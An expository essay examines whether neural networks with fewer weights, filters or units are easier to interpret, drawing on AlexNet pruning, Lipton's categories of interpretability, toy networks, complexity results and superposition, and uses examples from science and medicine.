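# Does a neural network with fewer weights tell us more? Model size, interpretability, and small models in science and medicine

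## Weights, filters and the two ways of interpreting a network

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, into an output, such as a score for each of a thousand kinds of object. Its output for a given input depends on numbers called weights, each of which sets how strongly one part of the network affects another. A training procedure starts with random weights and adjusts them a little at a time until the outputs match a large collection of examples. The trained weights determine what the network does with any input, and anyone with the file can read them all, so in a sense nothing about the network is hidden, but there are a great many weights to read. AlexNet, which won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012 and appears in much of the research on this subject, has about 60 million, and some later networks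 have many billions.

Many researchers hold that the number of weights keeps people from understanding a network, and some of them conclude that science and medicine would do better with smaller networks. Abbasi-Asl and Yu (2021), in *Structural Compression of Convolutional Neural Networks with Applications in Interpretability*, write that the huge number of weights and filters makes convolutional networks, a standard kind for images, "hard or impossible to interpret", above all in science and medicine. A filter is a small block of weights that a network slides across an image. On this view, cutting the number while keeping the accuracy should make a network easier to interpret, and may even teach a scientist something about the cell, the disease or the brain area under study. Whether this is true depends on which of several quantities one cuts, and on which of at least two things one means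 by interpreting a network.

### Counting weights, filters and units

A neural network consists of layers of units, also called neurons. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a trained number called a weight, adds up the products and another trained number called the bias, and applies a simple fixed function to the sum. A very common choice is the rectified linear function, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result, called the unit's activation, is an input to units in the next layer. Weights and biases together are called parameters. There are far fewer biases than weights, so the number of parameters is nearly the same as the number of weights.

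In a fully connected layer, every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer, so the number of weights grows quickly with image size. Stanford CS231n's *Convolutional Neural Networks*, a set of course notes, gives a figure of 3,072 weights for a single such unit if the input is a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, and 120,000 if it is 200 by 200. Filters need far fewer weights because the network computes the same weighted sum at successive positions in the image, on the assumption that a pattern worth detecting in one place is worth detecting in others. After training, one filter may detect edges at a certain angle and another may detect blotches of a certain colour.

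AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters. Each spans 11 by 11 pixels and all three colour channels, so it has 363 weights, and the layer has 96 × 363 = 34,848. The filters move four pixels at a time over a 227 by 227 image, so they stop at 55 positions across and 55 down. Each filter produces one activation per position. The Stanford notes count each activation as the output of a separate unit that shares its weights with the other units from the same filter, which gives 55 × 55 × 96 = 290,400 units. Without this sharing, the layer would need about 105.7 million parameters, more than all of AlexNet has. The layer therefore has 96 parts if we count filters, about 35,000 if we count weights, and about 290,000 if we count units.

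The counts differ even more across the whole network. *Automated Pruning for Deep Neural Network Compression* (2017) lists the weights in each layer, and Abbasi-Asl and Yu give the number of filters and the number of operations per image for each convolutional layer. A fully connected layer uses each weight in one multiplication per image.

| Layer | Filters | Weights | Multiplications per image |
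|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 96 | 35,000 | 105 million |
| Convolutional 2 | 256 | 307,000 | 224 million |
| Convolutional 3 | 384 | 885,000 | 150 million |
| Convolutional 4 | 384 | 663,000 | 112 million |
| Convolutional 5 | 256 | 442,000 | 75 million |
| Fully connected 6 | none | 38 million | 38 million |
| Fully connected 7 | none | 17 million | 17 million |
| Fully connected 8 | none | 4 million | 4 million |

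All 1,376 of AlexNet's filters are in its convolutional layers, which hold under 4 per cent of the weights but account for roughly nine tenths of the arithmetic. *A Systematic DNN Weight Pruning Framework using Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers* (2018) points out the same imbalance for engineering reasons. Anyone who wants a "smaller" AlexNet therefore has to specify whether it should have fewer weights, fewer filters or less arithmetic.

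Pruning means removing weights, filters or units from a network, usually with some retraining afterwards. *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks* (2015) reports a ninefold cut in AlexNet's weights, with 84 per cent of the weights surviving in the first layer but only 9 per cent in the largest fully connected layer. A network can lose nine in ten of its weights this way and still have all its filters. Removing a filter also removes the weights in the next layer that act on its output. A filter in AlexNet's fifth layer has only about 1,700 weights of its own, but removing it also removes about 148,000 in the next layer.

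A network is sparse if most of its weights are zero and dense if almost none are. A sparse network can have as many units as a dense one, with fewer connections between them. Distillation is another way to make a small model, which is trained to reproduce the outputs of a large one.

### The argument from fewer pictures

Abbasi-Asl and Yu define interpretability as the ability to explain or present a model's decisions in terms that a human, "say a biologist or a radiologist", can understand. They begin with weights but soon move to filters. People commonly examine a convolutional network by looking at pictures of its filters. The weights of a first-layer filter can be displayed directly as a small coloured tile. Deeper filters act on the output of other filters rather than on colours, so Abbasi-Asl and Yu fed AlexNet a million image patches and displayed the nine that activated each filter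 most.

Ninety-six tiles fit on a page, but Abbasi-Asl and Yu found it hard to show all 256 filters of the second layer, and they sorted them by eye into groups that responded to similar patterns. Inspecting layers two to five this way would mean looking at 1,280 filters and 11,520 patches. If many of the filters do much the same job, removing the surplus gives the viewer fewer to look at with little loss of information. Their pruning method therefore removes the filters whose loss reduces accuracy least. They conclude that people will find the resulting networks easier to investigate "for possible domain knowledge gain", meaning knowledge about the thing modelled rather than about the model.

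This argument is sensible, but it supports a narrower claim than the sentence about weights that introduces it. Abbasi-Asl and Yu distinguish "weight compression", which removes individual weights, from "structural compression", which removes whole filters. Only structural compression reduces the number of pictures a viewer must inspect. An AlexNet with a tenth of its weights but all of its filters would still have just as many.

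A more demanding version of the claim is about the weights themselves. Jason Yosinski, a computer scientist who builds tools for looking inside networks, told the science magazine Nautilus that to have some understanding of AlexNet "you'd have to have some understanding of these 60 million numbers". On this view, pictures of filters are not enough, even if there are only a few filters. According to the same article, panellists discussing interpretability at a 2016 machine-learning workshop more or less agreed that an interpretable model must be simple. But they could not agree whether the simplest model was the one with the fewest input features, the one that drew the sharpest distinctions or the smallest program.

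### Transparency and post-hoc explanation

At the same workshop, Lipton (2016) complained in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that researchers kept calling models interpretable without saying what they meant, and divided the meanings into two families, transparency and post-hoc explanation. Transparency is about how the model works. Post-hoc explanation is about what else we can learn from a trained model besides its predictions, and it need not describe how the model works. Lipton compared this to the way people give reasons for their decisions although nobody can follow what went on in their brains, which means human decisions have post-hoc explanations but no transparency.

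Transparency in turn has three levels in Lipton's scheme, and a reduction in size bears on each of them differently.

A model has simulatability if a person can take an input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation up to the output. "Reasonable" is vague, but Lipton reckons that human powers are so limited that the vagueness covers only a few orders of magnitude. AlexNet is well beyond that range. At one multiplication a second, nonstop, the first layer would take more than three years for a single image, and the five convolutional layers together about 21. Lipton notes that a large model can take little work to step through, since a decision tree may have a vast number of nodes while each prediction follows one short path from root to leaf. In AlexNet, a layer with few weights takes a lot of work. The first layer has the fewest weights, but the network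 uses each of them at 3,025 positions, so the layer needs nearly three times as much arithmetic as the layer with the most weights. A convolutional network with few weights is therefore not necessarily simulatable. Still, the case for small models is strongest at the level of simulatability. Lipton argues that a linear model, rule list or decision tree with enough inputs, rules or branches could be less transparent than a comparatively compact neural network. Many readers at the time would have found this odd, because those kinds of model had a reputation for being inherently interpretable.

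Decomposability requires that each input, parameter and calculation have an intuitive meaning. A node in a decision tree, for example, might stand for all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150. A small model can fail this requirement if an earlier program has transformed its inputs so heavily that they are no longer recognizable. Making a model smaller can even make it harder to interpret. Lipton gives the example of a linear model that predicts flu, in which the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. Dropping those inputs to shorten the model may therefore reverse the sign of the vaccination weight.

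Algorithmic transparency, the last level, concerns what one can prove about the training procedure. For a linear model, one can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on a new dataset. Lipton found no such guarantee for deep networks. Their training methods worked well in practice, but researchers did not understand why.

Post-hoc explanations include verbal justifications, pictures of what a unit responds to, and lists of training examples that resemble the case in hand. A common kind for images is the saliency map, which marks the pixels on which the output depended most. It is usually computed from the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. These methods are attractive because they leave the model unchanged, so no accuracy is lost. Lipton worries that the explanations can be plausible but wrong, especially if somebody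 has tuned them to please. The methods also give users no way to determine which of several explanations to believe. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University who builds rule-based models for medicine and criminal justice, made a related objection to Nautilus: "You could have many explanations for what a complex model is doing".

Abbasi-Asl and Yu make nearly the same distinction but draw the line in a different place. They contrast post-hoc explanation with the "algorithmic interpretability and transparency of the learning mechanism", which they describe as how the model "learns and works". Lipton's algorithmic transparency covers only how a model learns, and he places how it works under simulatability and decomposability. A reader who knows Lipton's paper could easily take their phrase more narrowly than they intend. Lipton's narrower sense seems worth keeping, because a network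 can be easy to work through even if its training process comes with no guarantees.

They recommend fewer filters "from the perspective of post-hoc interpretability", because there is less to visualise. They do not say that anyone could step through the pruned network, or that its training becomes better understood. The border between post-hoc interpretability and transparency is not sharp, though. Lipton says that some post-hoc techniques try to find out what individual parameters do, an aim he classes under transparency, and filter pictures are an example. A tile from the first layer shows the weights themselves, so it describes the mechanism, but nine patches from the fourth layer show how a filter behaved on a sample of images, and the viewer has to guess from them what it computes.

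### A network with six weights

A network small enough to write out in full makes the difference between the two approaches easier to see. It has two inputs, two hidden units, one output and no biases:

f(x₁, x₂) = relu(x₁ − x₂) + relu(x₂ − x₁)

One hidden unit has the weights +1 and −1, the other has −1 and +1, and the output adds the two activations with a weight of +1 each. We can see from these six weights that whichever input is larger, one hidden unit passes on the difference and the other gives zero. The output is therefore the absolute difference |x₁ − x₂| for every pair of numbers, including pairs that nobody has tried.

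Now suppose that somebody cannot see the weights and asks for a gradient explanation instead. At (3, 1) the output is 2 and the gradient is (+1, −1), so a small increase in x₁ raises the output and a small increase in x₂ lowers it. At (1, 3) the output is again 2, but the gradient is (−1, +1). A user who saw only the first explanation would conclude that x₁ counts in favour and x₂ against, and a user who saw only the second would conclude the reverse. Each explanation is correct near its own point, but neither gives the rule. At (2, 2) the function has a kink and therefore no gradient. Software that follows the common convention of treating the slope of relu at zero as zero would return (0, 0), as though neither input mattered, even though changing either one alone would raise the output.

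*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) gives an example of a similar problem. Its two-input network outputs 0.5 when both inputs are 0 and 0.1 when both are −1, yet the gradient at (−1, −1) is zero with respect to both inputs, because the only ReLU between them and the output is off. The paper's method, DeepLIFT, compares each activation with its value under a chosen reference input, and attributes a third of the drop to x₁ and two thirds to x₂. This avoids the false zero, but it still explains the output only relative to the chosen reference.

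A user could still guess the six-weight network's rule with a post-hoc method, by computing the gradient at a few hundred points, plotting the results and noticing that the signs flip along the line x₁ = x₂. This takes little work with two inputs, but AlexNet has 154,587 (227 × 227 pixels in three colours), which is too many to plot this way.

Nor does reading always come as easily as it did here. The network

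0.5 × relu(2x₁ − 2x₂) + 2 × relu(0.5x₂ − 0.5x₁)

also has six weights and computes exactly the same function, but most people will need longer to recognise it. And in neither version do the weights tell anyone what x₁ and x₂ are. If they are blood pressure readings from the left and the right arm, a doctor will recognise the output as a quantity with a clinical meaning. If they are two unlabelled columns in a spreadsheet, the reader knows the model completely and has learned nothing about medicine.

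### Small networks and the training problem

The six-weight network is as simulatable as a network could be, but its training is harder to understand. Suppose a network of this shape is trained to learn the absolute difference from examples, by adjusting its weights to minimise the squared error. The weights given above have zero error, and so do the same weights with the two hidden units swapped. Averaging these two solutions weight by weight gives each hidden unit input weights of 0 and 0. The network then outputs zero for every input, which is wrong whenever x₁ and x₂ differ.

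On a convex, or bowl-shaped, error surface, the error halfway between two points is never more than the average of the errors at those points. Here the two ends have no error and the middle has some, so the surface is not convex. The argument relies on swapping hidden units, so it applies to a network with six weights as well as to one with sixty million. The solution is also not unique. Besides swapping hidden units, one can scale a hidden unit's incoming weights up and its outgoing weight down by the same factor, as in the rewritten version above, which gives infinitely many solutions. Training that started with all six weights at zero would never change the weights, because the gradient of the error is zero there even though the network's output is wrong.

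*On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, a survey by Fan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), notes that deep networks have highly non-convex error surfaces and that the lack of a unique solution makes them less transparent. It also cites a proof that even simple neural networks can behave chaotically, meaning that tiny changes at the start may lead to huge differences in the outcome. Small size therefore makes a network simulatable and perhaps partly decomposable, but does not by itself make it algorithmically transparent in Lipton's sense.

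In the toy example, it hardly matters which solution training finds, so long as the finished network is readable, because all the solutions above compute the same function. With real, noisy data, two training runs may produce networks that fit the examples equally well but give different outputs on other inputs. A scientist would then have two readable rules and no obvious way to choose between them.

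### Accuracy of prediction and accuracy of description

*Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) gives a general rule for that situation, which is not to interpret parts of a model that change when the data or the model changes slightly. Abbasi-Asl and Yu are two of its five authors, so its framework is a fair standard for their later claim. The framework has three criteria for judging how well someone can extract knowledge about the world from a model.

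Predictive accuracy is how well the model captures the real relationship in the data, which we estimate by testing it on examples outside the training set. Descriptive accuracy is how well an interpretation captures what the model has learned. Relevancy is whether an interpretation gives a particular audience insight into the problem they have chosen, so an interpretation that is relevant to a patient may be of no use to a statistician. Reading the six weights gives a perfectly accurate description of the model, while the gradient at (3, 1) gives a partial one. But if the quantity that matters in nature is the ratio of x₁ to x₂ rather than their difference, the model is poor even though the weights describe it perfectly.

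Murdoch and colleagues group interpretation methods by whether they are applied before or after training. Model-based methods restrict the form of the model before training so that people can understand it, which tends to raise descriptive accuracy but sometimes lowers predictive accuracy. Post-hoc methods describe a trained model without changing it, so its predictive accuracy stays the same and only the quality of the description is in question. Fan and colleagues point out that a description accurate in every respect would be the model itself. This limit also applies to distillation when people use the small copy to explain the large original.

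Murdoch and colleagues define sparsity as a limit on the number of non-zero parameters. They expect it to help on all three of the framework's criteria when the relationship being modelled depends on only a few things. Otherwise the limit lowers accuracy, and they consider model-based methods best suited to fairly simple relationships. One of the strongest examples in favour of small models is their example of a simulatable model, which predicts whether a patient with atrial fibrillation, a disorder of the heart's rhythm, will have a stroke within a year. Researchers built it from the records of 12,586 patients. It consists of seven if-then statements, which a doctor can apply from memory, and its accuracy was competitive with that of other methods.

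A network with pruned filters does not fit neatly into either stage. Pruning changes the model, which may reduce its predictive accuracy, and the pictures produced afterwards are still post-hoc descriptions that have to be checked for accuracy. Medical researchers have adopted the three criteria. *Ideal algorithms in healthcare* recommends them for clinical algorithms and notes that descriptive accuracy is difficult to achieve with deep networks. *Two-step pragmatic subgroup discovery for heterogeneous treatment effects analyses* uses them in searching for groups of patients who respond differently to a treatment.

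Accurate prediction and accurate description together do not amount to a discovery. Murdoch and colleagues describe a well-known case in which researchers modelled the risk of death among 14,199 pneumonia patients from 46 features. The model added up separate curves for single features and heat maps for pairs, each of which people could inspect by itself. One of these pieces showed asthma lowering the risk of death. The description was accurate and the pattern was in the data, but only because the patients with asthma had received aggressive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit would have put them in danger. Nautilus describes a team in Pittsburgh that found a similar pattern in a set of human-readable rules. The team's neural networks predicted better but were much harder to check for the pattern. The readable models made the pattern visible, but recognizing it as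 a problem required someone who already knew about asthma.

Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, build this last step into their definitions. They use "interpretability" for a model's structure and "explainability", in a sense of their own, for whether people can connect that structure to existing knowledge of the physical system. On structure, they agree with those who blame size. They take it as an axiom that machine-learned models differ from classical ones such as Newton's laws only in size, and they compare interpretability to the length of the shortest description of the model. They also accept that special parameter values such as zero can make a model more transparent, which is the idea behind sparsity. Connecting the structure to physics is a further task, and usually the harder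 one. Their example of a model that people can interpret but not explain is a convolutional layer. People can look at its filters and activations, but what they see tends to remain qualitative and visual, and is difficult to relate to anything of physical significance. If that is right, an AlexNet with fewer filters would be quicker to inspect but about as difficult to connect to physics. Lipton thought in 2016 that linear models had the better record in the study of the natural world, but he knew of no theoretical reason why this had to be so.

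## What theory says about size and understanding

A large network can compute the same function as a small one and still be much harder to read. For example, we can replace each of the two hidden units in the six-weight network for |x₁ − x₂| with 50 copies that have the same input weights as the original. If the output weights in each group of 50 add up to 1, the group contributes the same amount to the output as the original unit did. The new network has 100 hidden units with three weights each, or 300 weights in total, and gives the same output as the small one for every pair of numbers.

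### Copies and reorderings

No single weight now shows the rule, so to find it a reader must notice that the units fall into two groups and add up the output weights in each. Experiments on single units do not help much either. If every output weight is 0.02, switching off one unit changes the output by 2 per cent or not at all. If the weights are uneven, one copy might have an output weight of 3 while the other 49 add up to −2. Switching off that copy would turn an output of 2 into −4, and a reader might think it the most important unit in the network, although it only duplicates the other 49.

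Copies also increase the number of ways to explain which units produced an output. Suppose every output weight in the large network is 0.02, and both networks must detect whether two inputs differ by at least 1. For the inputs (3, 1), one hidden unit of the small network is enough to produce a yes. In the large network, any 25 of the 50 copies are enough, and there are about 126 trillion ways to choose them.

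Swapping hidden units also leaves the function unchanged, as it did in the six-weight network, so a layer of n different units has n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 equivalent orderings. That is 2 for the small network and about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ for a layer of 100 units. This adds little difficulty to reading a single network, because anyone who understands the layer in one order understands it in all of them. It matters more when a scientist wants to compare two networks, since two training runs may arrive at the same solution and a weight-by-weight comparison could still show no resemblance.

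Some layers allow even more freedom. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, give the example of word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words in a language model. Multiplying every list by an invertible matrix and undoing the multiplication in the next layer's weights gives a model that behaves identically, so the individual numbers have no particular meaning. In a layer of ReLU units, the activation function rules out most of these changes, and the units can only be reordered or scaled by positive numbers.

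All this makes a network harder to read without making its function more complicated. The 300-weight network has a short description (two units, 50 copies of each), and a program that grouped units with proportional input weights would quickly reduce it to six weights. Trained networks are unlikely to be so tidy, but the example shows that a count of weights can greatly overstate how much there is to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tie understanding to compression for similar reasons, but add that compression alone is not enough, since a zip file is no easier to understand than the original. A useful short description must also describe the network in terms of the right parts, which they think are generally neither weights nor units.

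### The cost of answering questions about a model

A computer could do the reading for us. The important thing is then how fast the computation needed for an answer grows with the size of the model. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) studies this for three kinds of model whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. A perceptron is a linear model that adds up its weighted inputs and outputs 1 if the total reaches a threshold. A free binary decision diagram is a flow chart that tests one input at a time and never tests the same input twice on one path. Decision trees are a special case of these diagrams. A multilayer perceptron is a fully connected network with hidden layers, which here use ReLU units.

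The three main queries they considered are easiest to follow on a small example. Suppose a perceptron takes four yes-or-no findings about a patient, with weights 5, 3, 2 and 2, and recommends treatment if the weights of the findings present add up to at least 7. A patient with only the first two findings scores 8.

The answer to the "minimum change required" query is the smallest number of inputs one must flip to change the output. Here it is one, because removing either finding brings the total below 7. The answer to the "minimum sufficient reason" query is the smallest set of inputs whose values settle the output whatever the others are. Here that set is the first two findings, since with only one of them the total might be just 5 or 3. For the "count completions" query, one fixes some inputs and counts the settings of the others that give an output of 1. With the first finding present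 and the other three left open, seven of the eight settings lead to treatment.

With hundreds of inputs the same questions can become very expensive. Computer scientists sort problems into classes by how the time to solve them grows in the worst case:

- A problem is in PTIME if some algorithm always solves it in polynomial time, meaning within a fixed power of the problem's size.
- A yes-or-no problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one may take much longer. The NP-complete problems are the hardest of these. A fast algorithm for any one of them would give fast algorithms for all, and most researchers believe that none exists.
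- Σ₂ᵖ contains the problems that would be in NP if one also had a device that answered any NP question instantly.
- #P contains counting problems, which ask how many solutions there are. Researchers widely believe that its hardest problems are harder than those in Σ₂ᵖ.

"Complete" means among the hardest in the class. Barceló and colleagues proved the following.

| Query | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
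|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | PTIME | PTIME | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | PTIME | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Count completions | PTIME | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The first two queries are easy for a perceptron because one can rank the inputs by how much each contributes to the output and take them in that order. They are hard for multilayer networks because ReLU units can act as logic gates. For inputs of 0 and 1, relu(1 − x) computes NOT x, and relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1) computes x₁ AND x₂. A network can therefore encode any logical formula, so questions about networks are at least as hard as the corresponding questions about formulas. Finding a small sufficient reason is harder still because one has to find a set of inputs and then confirm that no setting of the others would change the output, which is itself a hard problem.

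These results support the reputation of linear models and trees as easier to interpret, though neither beats the other on every query. Counting is in the same complexity class for perceptrons as for multilayer networks, but Barceló and colleagues show that a fast algorithm can approximate the count for perceptrons and, under standard assumptions, not for multilayer networks. *Even-if Explanations* (2024) finds the same advantage over multilayer networks for a query about how many inputs could change without altering the output. All these queries cover every combination of inputs, including combinations that no real patient has, so one might add a second model to rule those out. *Hard to Explain* (2024) proves that if either of the two models is a multilayer network, the yes-or-no queries are as hard as for multilayer networks alone. A hospital that used a neural network to screen the inputs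 of a decision tree would therefore lose the tree's advantage on these queries.

The comparison so far is between kinds of model and shows little about the effect of the number of weights. The crudest way to find the minimum change is to run the model on every possible combination of input values. With n binary inputs that takes 2ⁿ runs, and the time for each run is roughly proportional to the number of weights. Halving the number of weights therefore roughly halves the total time, but so does removing one input. A network with 20 inputs needs about a million runs, however many weights it has, and one with 100 inputs needs about 10³⁰.

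The hardness results already hold for networks with only a few layers, so the ordinary complexity classes cannot separate shallow networks from deep ones. Barceló and colleagues instead used parameterized complexity, which classifies problems by whether the fastest-growing part of the computing time depends only on one number that may be small in practice. For example, a computer can check whether some set of k points touches every line in a diagram. This takes time proportional to 2ᵏ times the size of the diagram, which is manageable for a huge diagram if k is small. Some other NP-complete problems seem to have no such method. Using this finer classification, they proved that the minimum-change query is easier for networks with 3t + 3 layers than for networks with 9t + 27, for every whole number t from 1 up. The smallest case compares 6 layers with 36. The proof limits the number of digits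 in each weight and relies on an unproven but standard kind of assumption about complexity classes. It does not imply that the query is easier for 6 layers than for 7, or that it is easy for either.

### Searching for circuits

These queries are about inputs. Researchers who want to know how a network works more often look for a circuit, the set of units that together carry out a task. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) analyses this search in multilayer perceptrons. A "sufficient circuit" is a set of units that gives the same output as the whole network when all other units are off. Deciding whether there is one below a certain size is NP-complete if the circuit must match the network on a single input, and Σ₂ᵖ-complete if it must match on every input. Related searches, such as for the fewest units whose removal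 changes the output, are at least NP-hard (no easier than the NP-complete problems). For many of these, Adolfi and colleagues also ruled out fast algorithms that come reliably close to the best answer.

Searching for a small sufficient circuit stays hard, in the parameterized sense, even when the network has few layers, inputs and outputs, and its largest weight and bias are small. The layers can still be wide. If depth and width were both small, the network would have few units, and one could try every subset of them, which takes 2ᵘ trials for u units. The time a brute-force search takes therefore depends mainly on the number of units, whereas for the earlier queries it depended on the number of inputs.

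Some weaker questions can be answered quickly. Adolfi and colleagues define a "quasi-minimal" circuit as a sufficient circuit that contains at least one known unit whose removal breaks it. One can find such a circuit by switching units off one at a time until the output changes, then restoring the last one. In the 300-weight network, with the inputs (3, 1) and the threshold of 1, this procedure ends with 25 working copies. If the units are removed in random order, it usually also leaves about two dozen units from the other group, which contribute nothing for this input, but the circuit is still quasi-minimal. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that a well-known automated method for finding circuits works in a similar way, which would explain why its circuits often contain superfluous units and fail on inputs outside the test set.

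Worst-case results show that no fast algorithm handles every network, assuming the usual beliefs about complexity classes, but trained networks may have some structure that makes them easier than the worst ones. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility in principle but think the evidence so far is against it. They also note that one can translate some of the NP-complete searches into logic problems that existing software often handles reasonably well.

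The gap between what is hard for a computer and what is hard for a person is wider. Two of the three queries are easy for the class of perceptrons, even though nobody could work through one with ten thousand inputs by hand. All three are hard for the family that includes the six-weight network, which most people can read in a minute. Complexity classes describe how the required computation grows across a whole family of models, so they imply nothing about any single model. Barceló and colleagues offer a formal notion of interpretability to compare with what people already believe, and they do not claim it is the right one.

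### More features than units

Elhage and colleagues gave the main theoretical reason to think that a smaller network can be harder to interpret. They use "feature" for a property of the input that a network represents, such as a curve or a dog's floppy ear. Ideally each unit would respond to one feature, but many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. Superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units, would explain this.

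They studied it in networks small enough to draw. Each network takes a list of feature values x, compresses it into a shorter list h, and tries to reconstruct the original:

h = Wx, x′ = relu(Wᵀh + b)

Every feature has its own column of the weight matrix W, which one can picture as an arrow in the space of h. To read a feature back, the network measures how far h lies along that feature's arrow. In one experiment five features of unequal importance had to fit into two dimensions. When the features were always present, training gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, four features fitted in, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90 per cent all five did, as the corners of a pentagon. (Features like these, which are rarely present, are also called sparse, but this has nothing to do with sparse networks,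 whose weights are mostly zero.)

In a regular pentagon, neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.31. If one feature is present at strength 1, its own reading is 1, its two neighbours' readings are 0.31, and the other two features' readings are −0.81. The ReLU sets the negative readings to zero. A small negative bias reduces the 0.31 readings, but it also lowers the reading of the feature that is present. Slightly longer arrows in the trained networks partly offset this.

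Serious errors occur when two features are present at once. If the two are not neighbours, each is read as only 0.19 before the bias is added, while the absent feature between them is read as 0.62. The rarer the features are, the less often such errors are possible. If each of the five is present half the time, independently of the others, two or more are present in 81 per cent of cases. This falls to 8 per cent if each is present a tenth of the time, and to about one case in a thousand if each is present a hundredth of the time. Dropping three of the five features instead loses information whenever any of those three is present, which happens in 27 per cent of cases if each is present a tenth of the time. Since training reduces the average error, it tends to pack rare features together despite the occasional errors this causes.

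The ReLU is essential to this. For a linear network without one, Elhage and colleagues write the error as roughly

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Wᵢ is the arrow for feature i and Iᵢ is the feature's importance. The first sum falls as the network represents more features. The second rises whenever two arrows are not at right angles. In a linear network the second sum always outweighs the gain from an extra feature, so it never pays to store more features than there are dimensions. With a ReLU, arrows that point away from each other cause no error as long as only one feature is present.

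The two dimensions in the pentagon experiment are not units in the usual sense, because they have no activation function. Elhage and colleagues then added a ReLU to the hidden layer and trained five hidden units on ten features. When features were present at least half the time, every unit represented a single feature. When features were present 5 to 8 per cent of the time, the five units stored eight features, and all of the units were polysemantic. At 4 per cent and below, each feature corresponded to a pair of units. Five units form exactly ten pairs, so each unit must belong to four pairs for every feature to have its own.

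Networks can also calculate with crowded features. Elhage and colleagues trained 40 hidden units to output the absolute values of 100 features. With two ReLU units per feature, as in the six-weight network, 40 units could handle only 20 features. When the features were rare enough, training found approximate solutions in which features shared units. At intermediate levels of rarity, many units had one main feature with a large weight and some minor ones with small weights. Nearly all of such a unit's strongest activations would come from its main feature. Nine-patch pictures like Abbasi-Asl and Yu's pictures of AlexNet's filters would therefore look clean, and a viewer would miss the minor features.

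Cutting units can therefore make each remaining one harder to read. With five units, each of the pentagon's five features could have had its own. A network with fewer units than features cannot do this, as *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out, so its features must share units or some must be dropped. Elhage and colleagues provisionally define a feature as anything that would reliably get its own unit in a sufficiently large network. They admit that this is slightly circular, but if it is even roughly right, the network that is easiest to read unit by unit would be larger than the ones we have.

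The crowding does not increase without limit. In a larger experiment with 400 equally important features, doubling the number of dimensions doubled the number of features stored. Halving the dimensions should then drop half of the features and leave the rest about as crowded as before. A reader would have fewer features to disentangle, but the network would also do less. Which features are dropped or crowded also depends on how common and useful they are. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes rare features as natural candidates for superposition, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions. This could be a problem in medicine, where the finding a doctor most needs to see may be a rare one.

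Elhage and colleagues ran these experiments on artificial data whose features they chose themselves, and they write that it is very unclear what carries over to real networks. They also cite real vision networks in which many units each respond to one recognisable thing, and large language models in which such units seem rare.

Superposition lets a network compute far more outputs than it has units, but not far more than it has parameters. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) reports Adler and Shavit's proof that, for a broad class of tasks, a network needs at least on the order of √(m log m) units and m log m parameters to compute m outputs in superposition. For a million outputs, ignoring constant factors and taking logarithms to base 2, this is about 4,500 units and 20 million parameters. Each unit in such a network has thousands of connections on average, and to understand what one unit does,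 a reader would have to make sense of all of them.

### Small models that are hard to understand

In *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) distinguish two meanings of parsimony that scientists tend to confuse. A model can be parsimonious because it has few meaningful components, or because it is inflexible and could fit only a narrow range of data. They accept that models with few components are often easier to understand and use, such as the small decision trees doctors have used to choose which accident victims to treat first. But they do not think parsimony is a reliable guide to interpretability.

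Their most extreme example is a model with a single parameter which, with the right value, can produce anything from a straight line to the outline of an elephant. A cruder model shows how this is possible. Its output for input k is the kth pair of digits after the decimal point of its parameter. If the parameter is 0.41598826, the outputs are 41, 59, 88 and 26, and a parameter with two thousand digits can hold a thousand arbitrary values. Having only one parameter doesn't make such a model simple. Barceló and colleagues avoid this problem by defining the size of a network as the number of bits needed to write down its weights, so that a long number counts for more than a short one.

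As another example, Dubova and colleagues cite intensive research on the great variety of behaviours that networks with two neurons can produce. These networks are recurrent, which means that activations feed back into the network and change over time. The six-weight network also has two hidden units, but it is easy to follow because its signals pass through only once.

Large models can be easier to understand than their size suggests. Dubova and colleagues compare a small dense model, in which every parameter responds to many inputs, with a large sparse one, in which only a few parameters respond to any given input. The sparse model may be easier to interpret because one can more readily see which parameters respond to which inputs. They also mention a model of working memory with thousands of neurons. It is hard to follow neuron by neuron, but researchers can make sense of it in terms of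 brain areas if they already know about those areas.

A fitted function can be simple even when the model has many parameters. Dubova and colleagues illustrate this with curves fitted to data from a polynomial of degree three. A curve of degree 20 predicted badly, but one of degree 1,000 predicted about as well as one of degree three, because the fitting procedure happened to favour smooth solutions among the many that fitted the data.

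Finally, a model that is easy to understand may give a false picture of the world. In one analysis they cite, LEGO sets for older children come out as more expensive, cheaper or no different, depending on whether the model includes the number and weight of the pieces. Lipton's vaccination weight has the same problem, and in the LEGO case a smaller model makes it worse.

### Two ways to remove nine weights in ten

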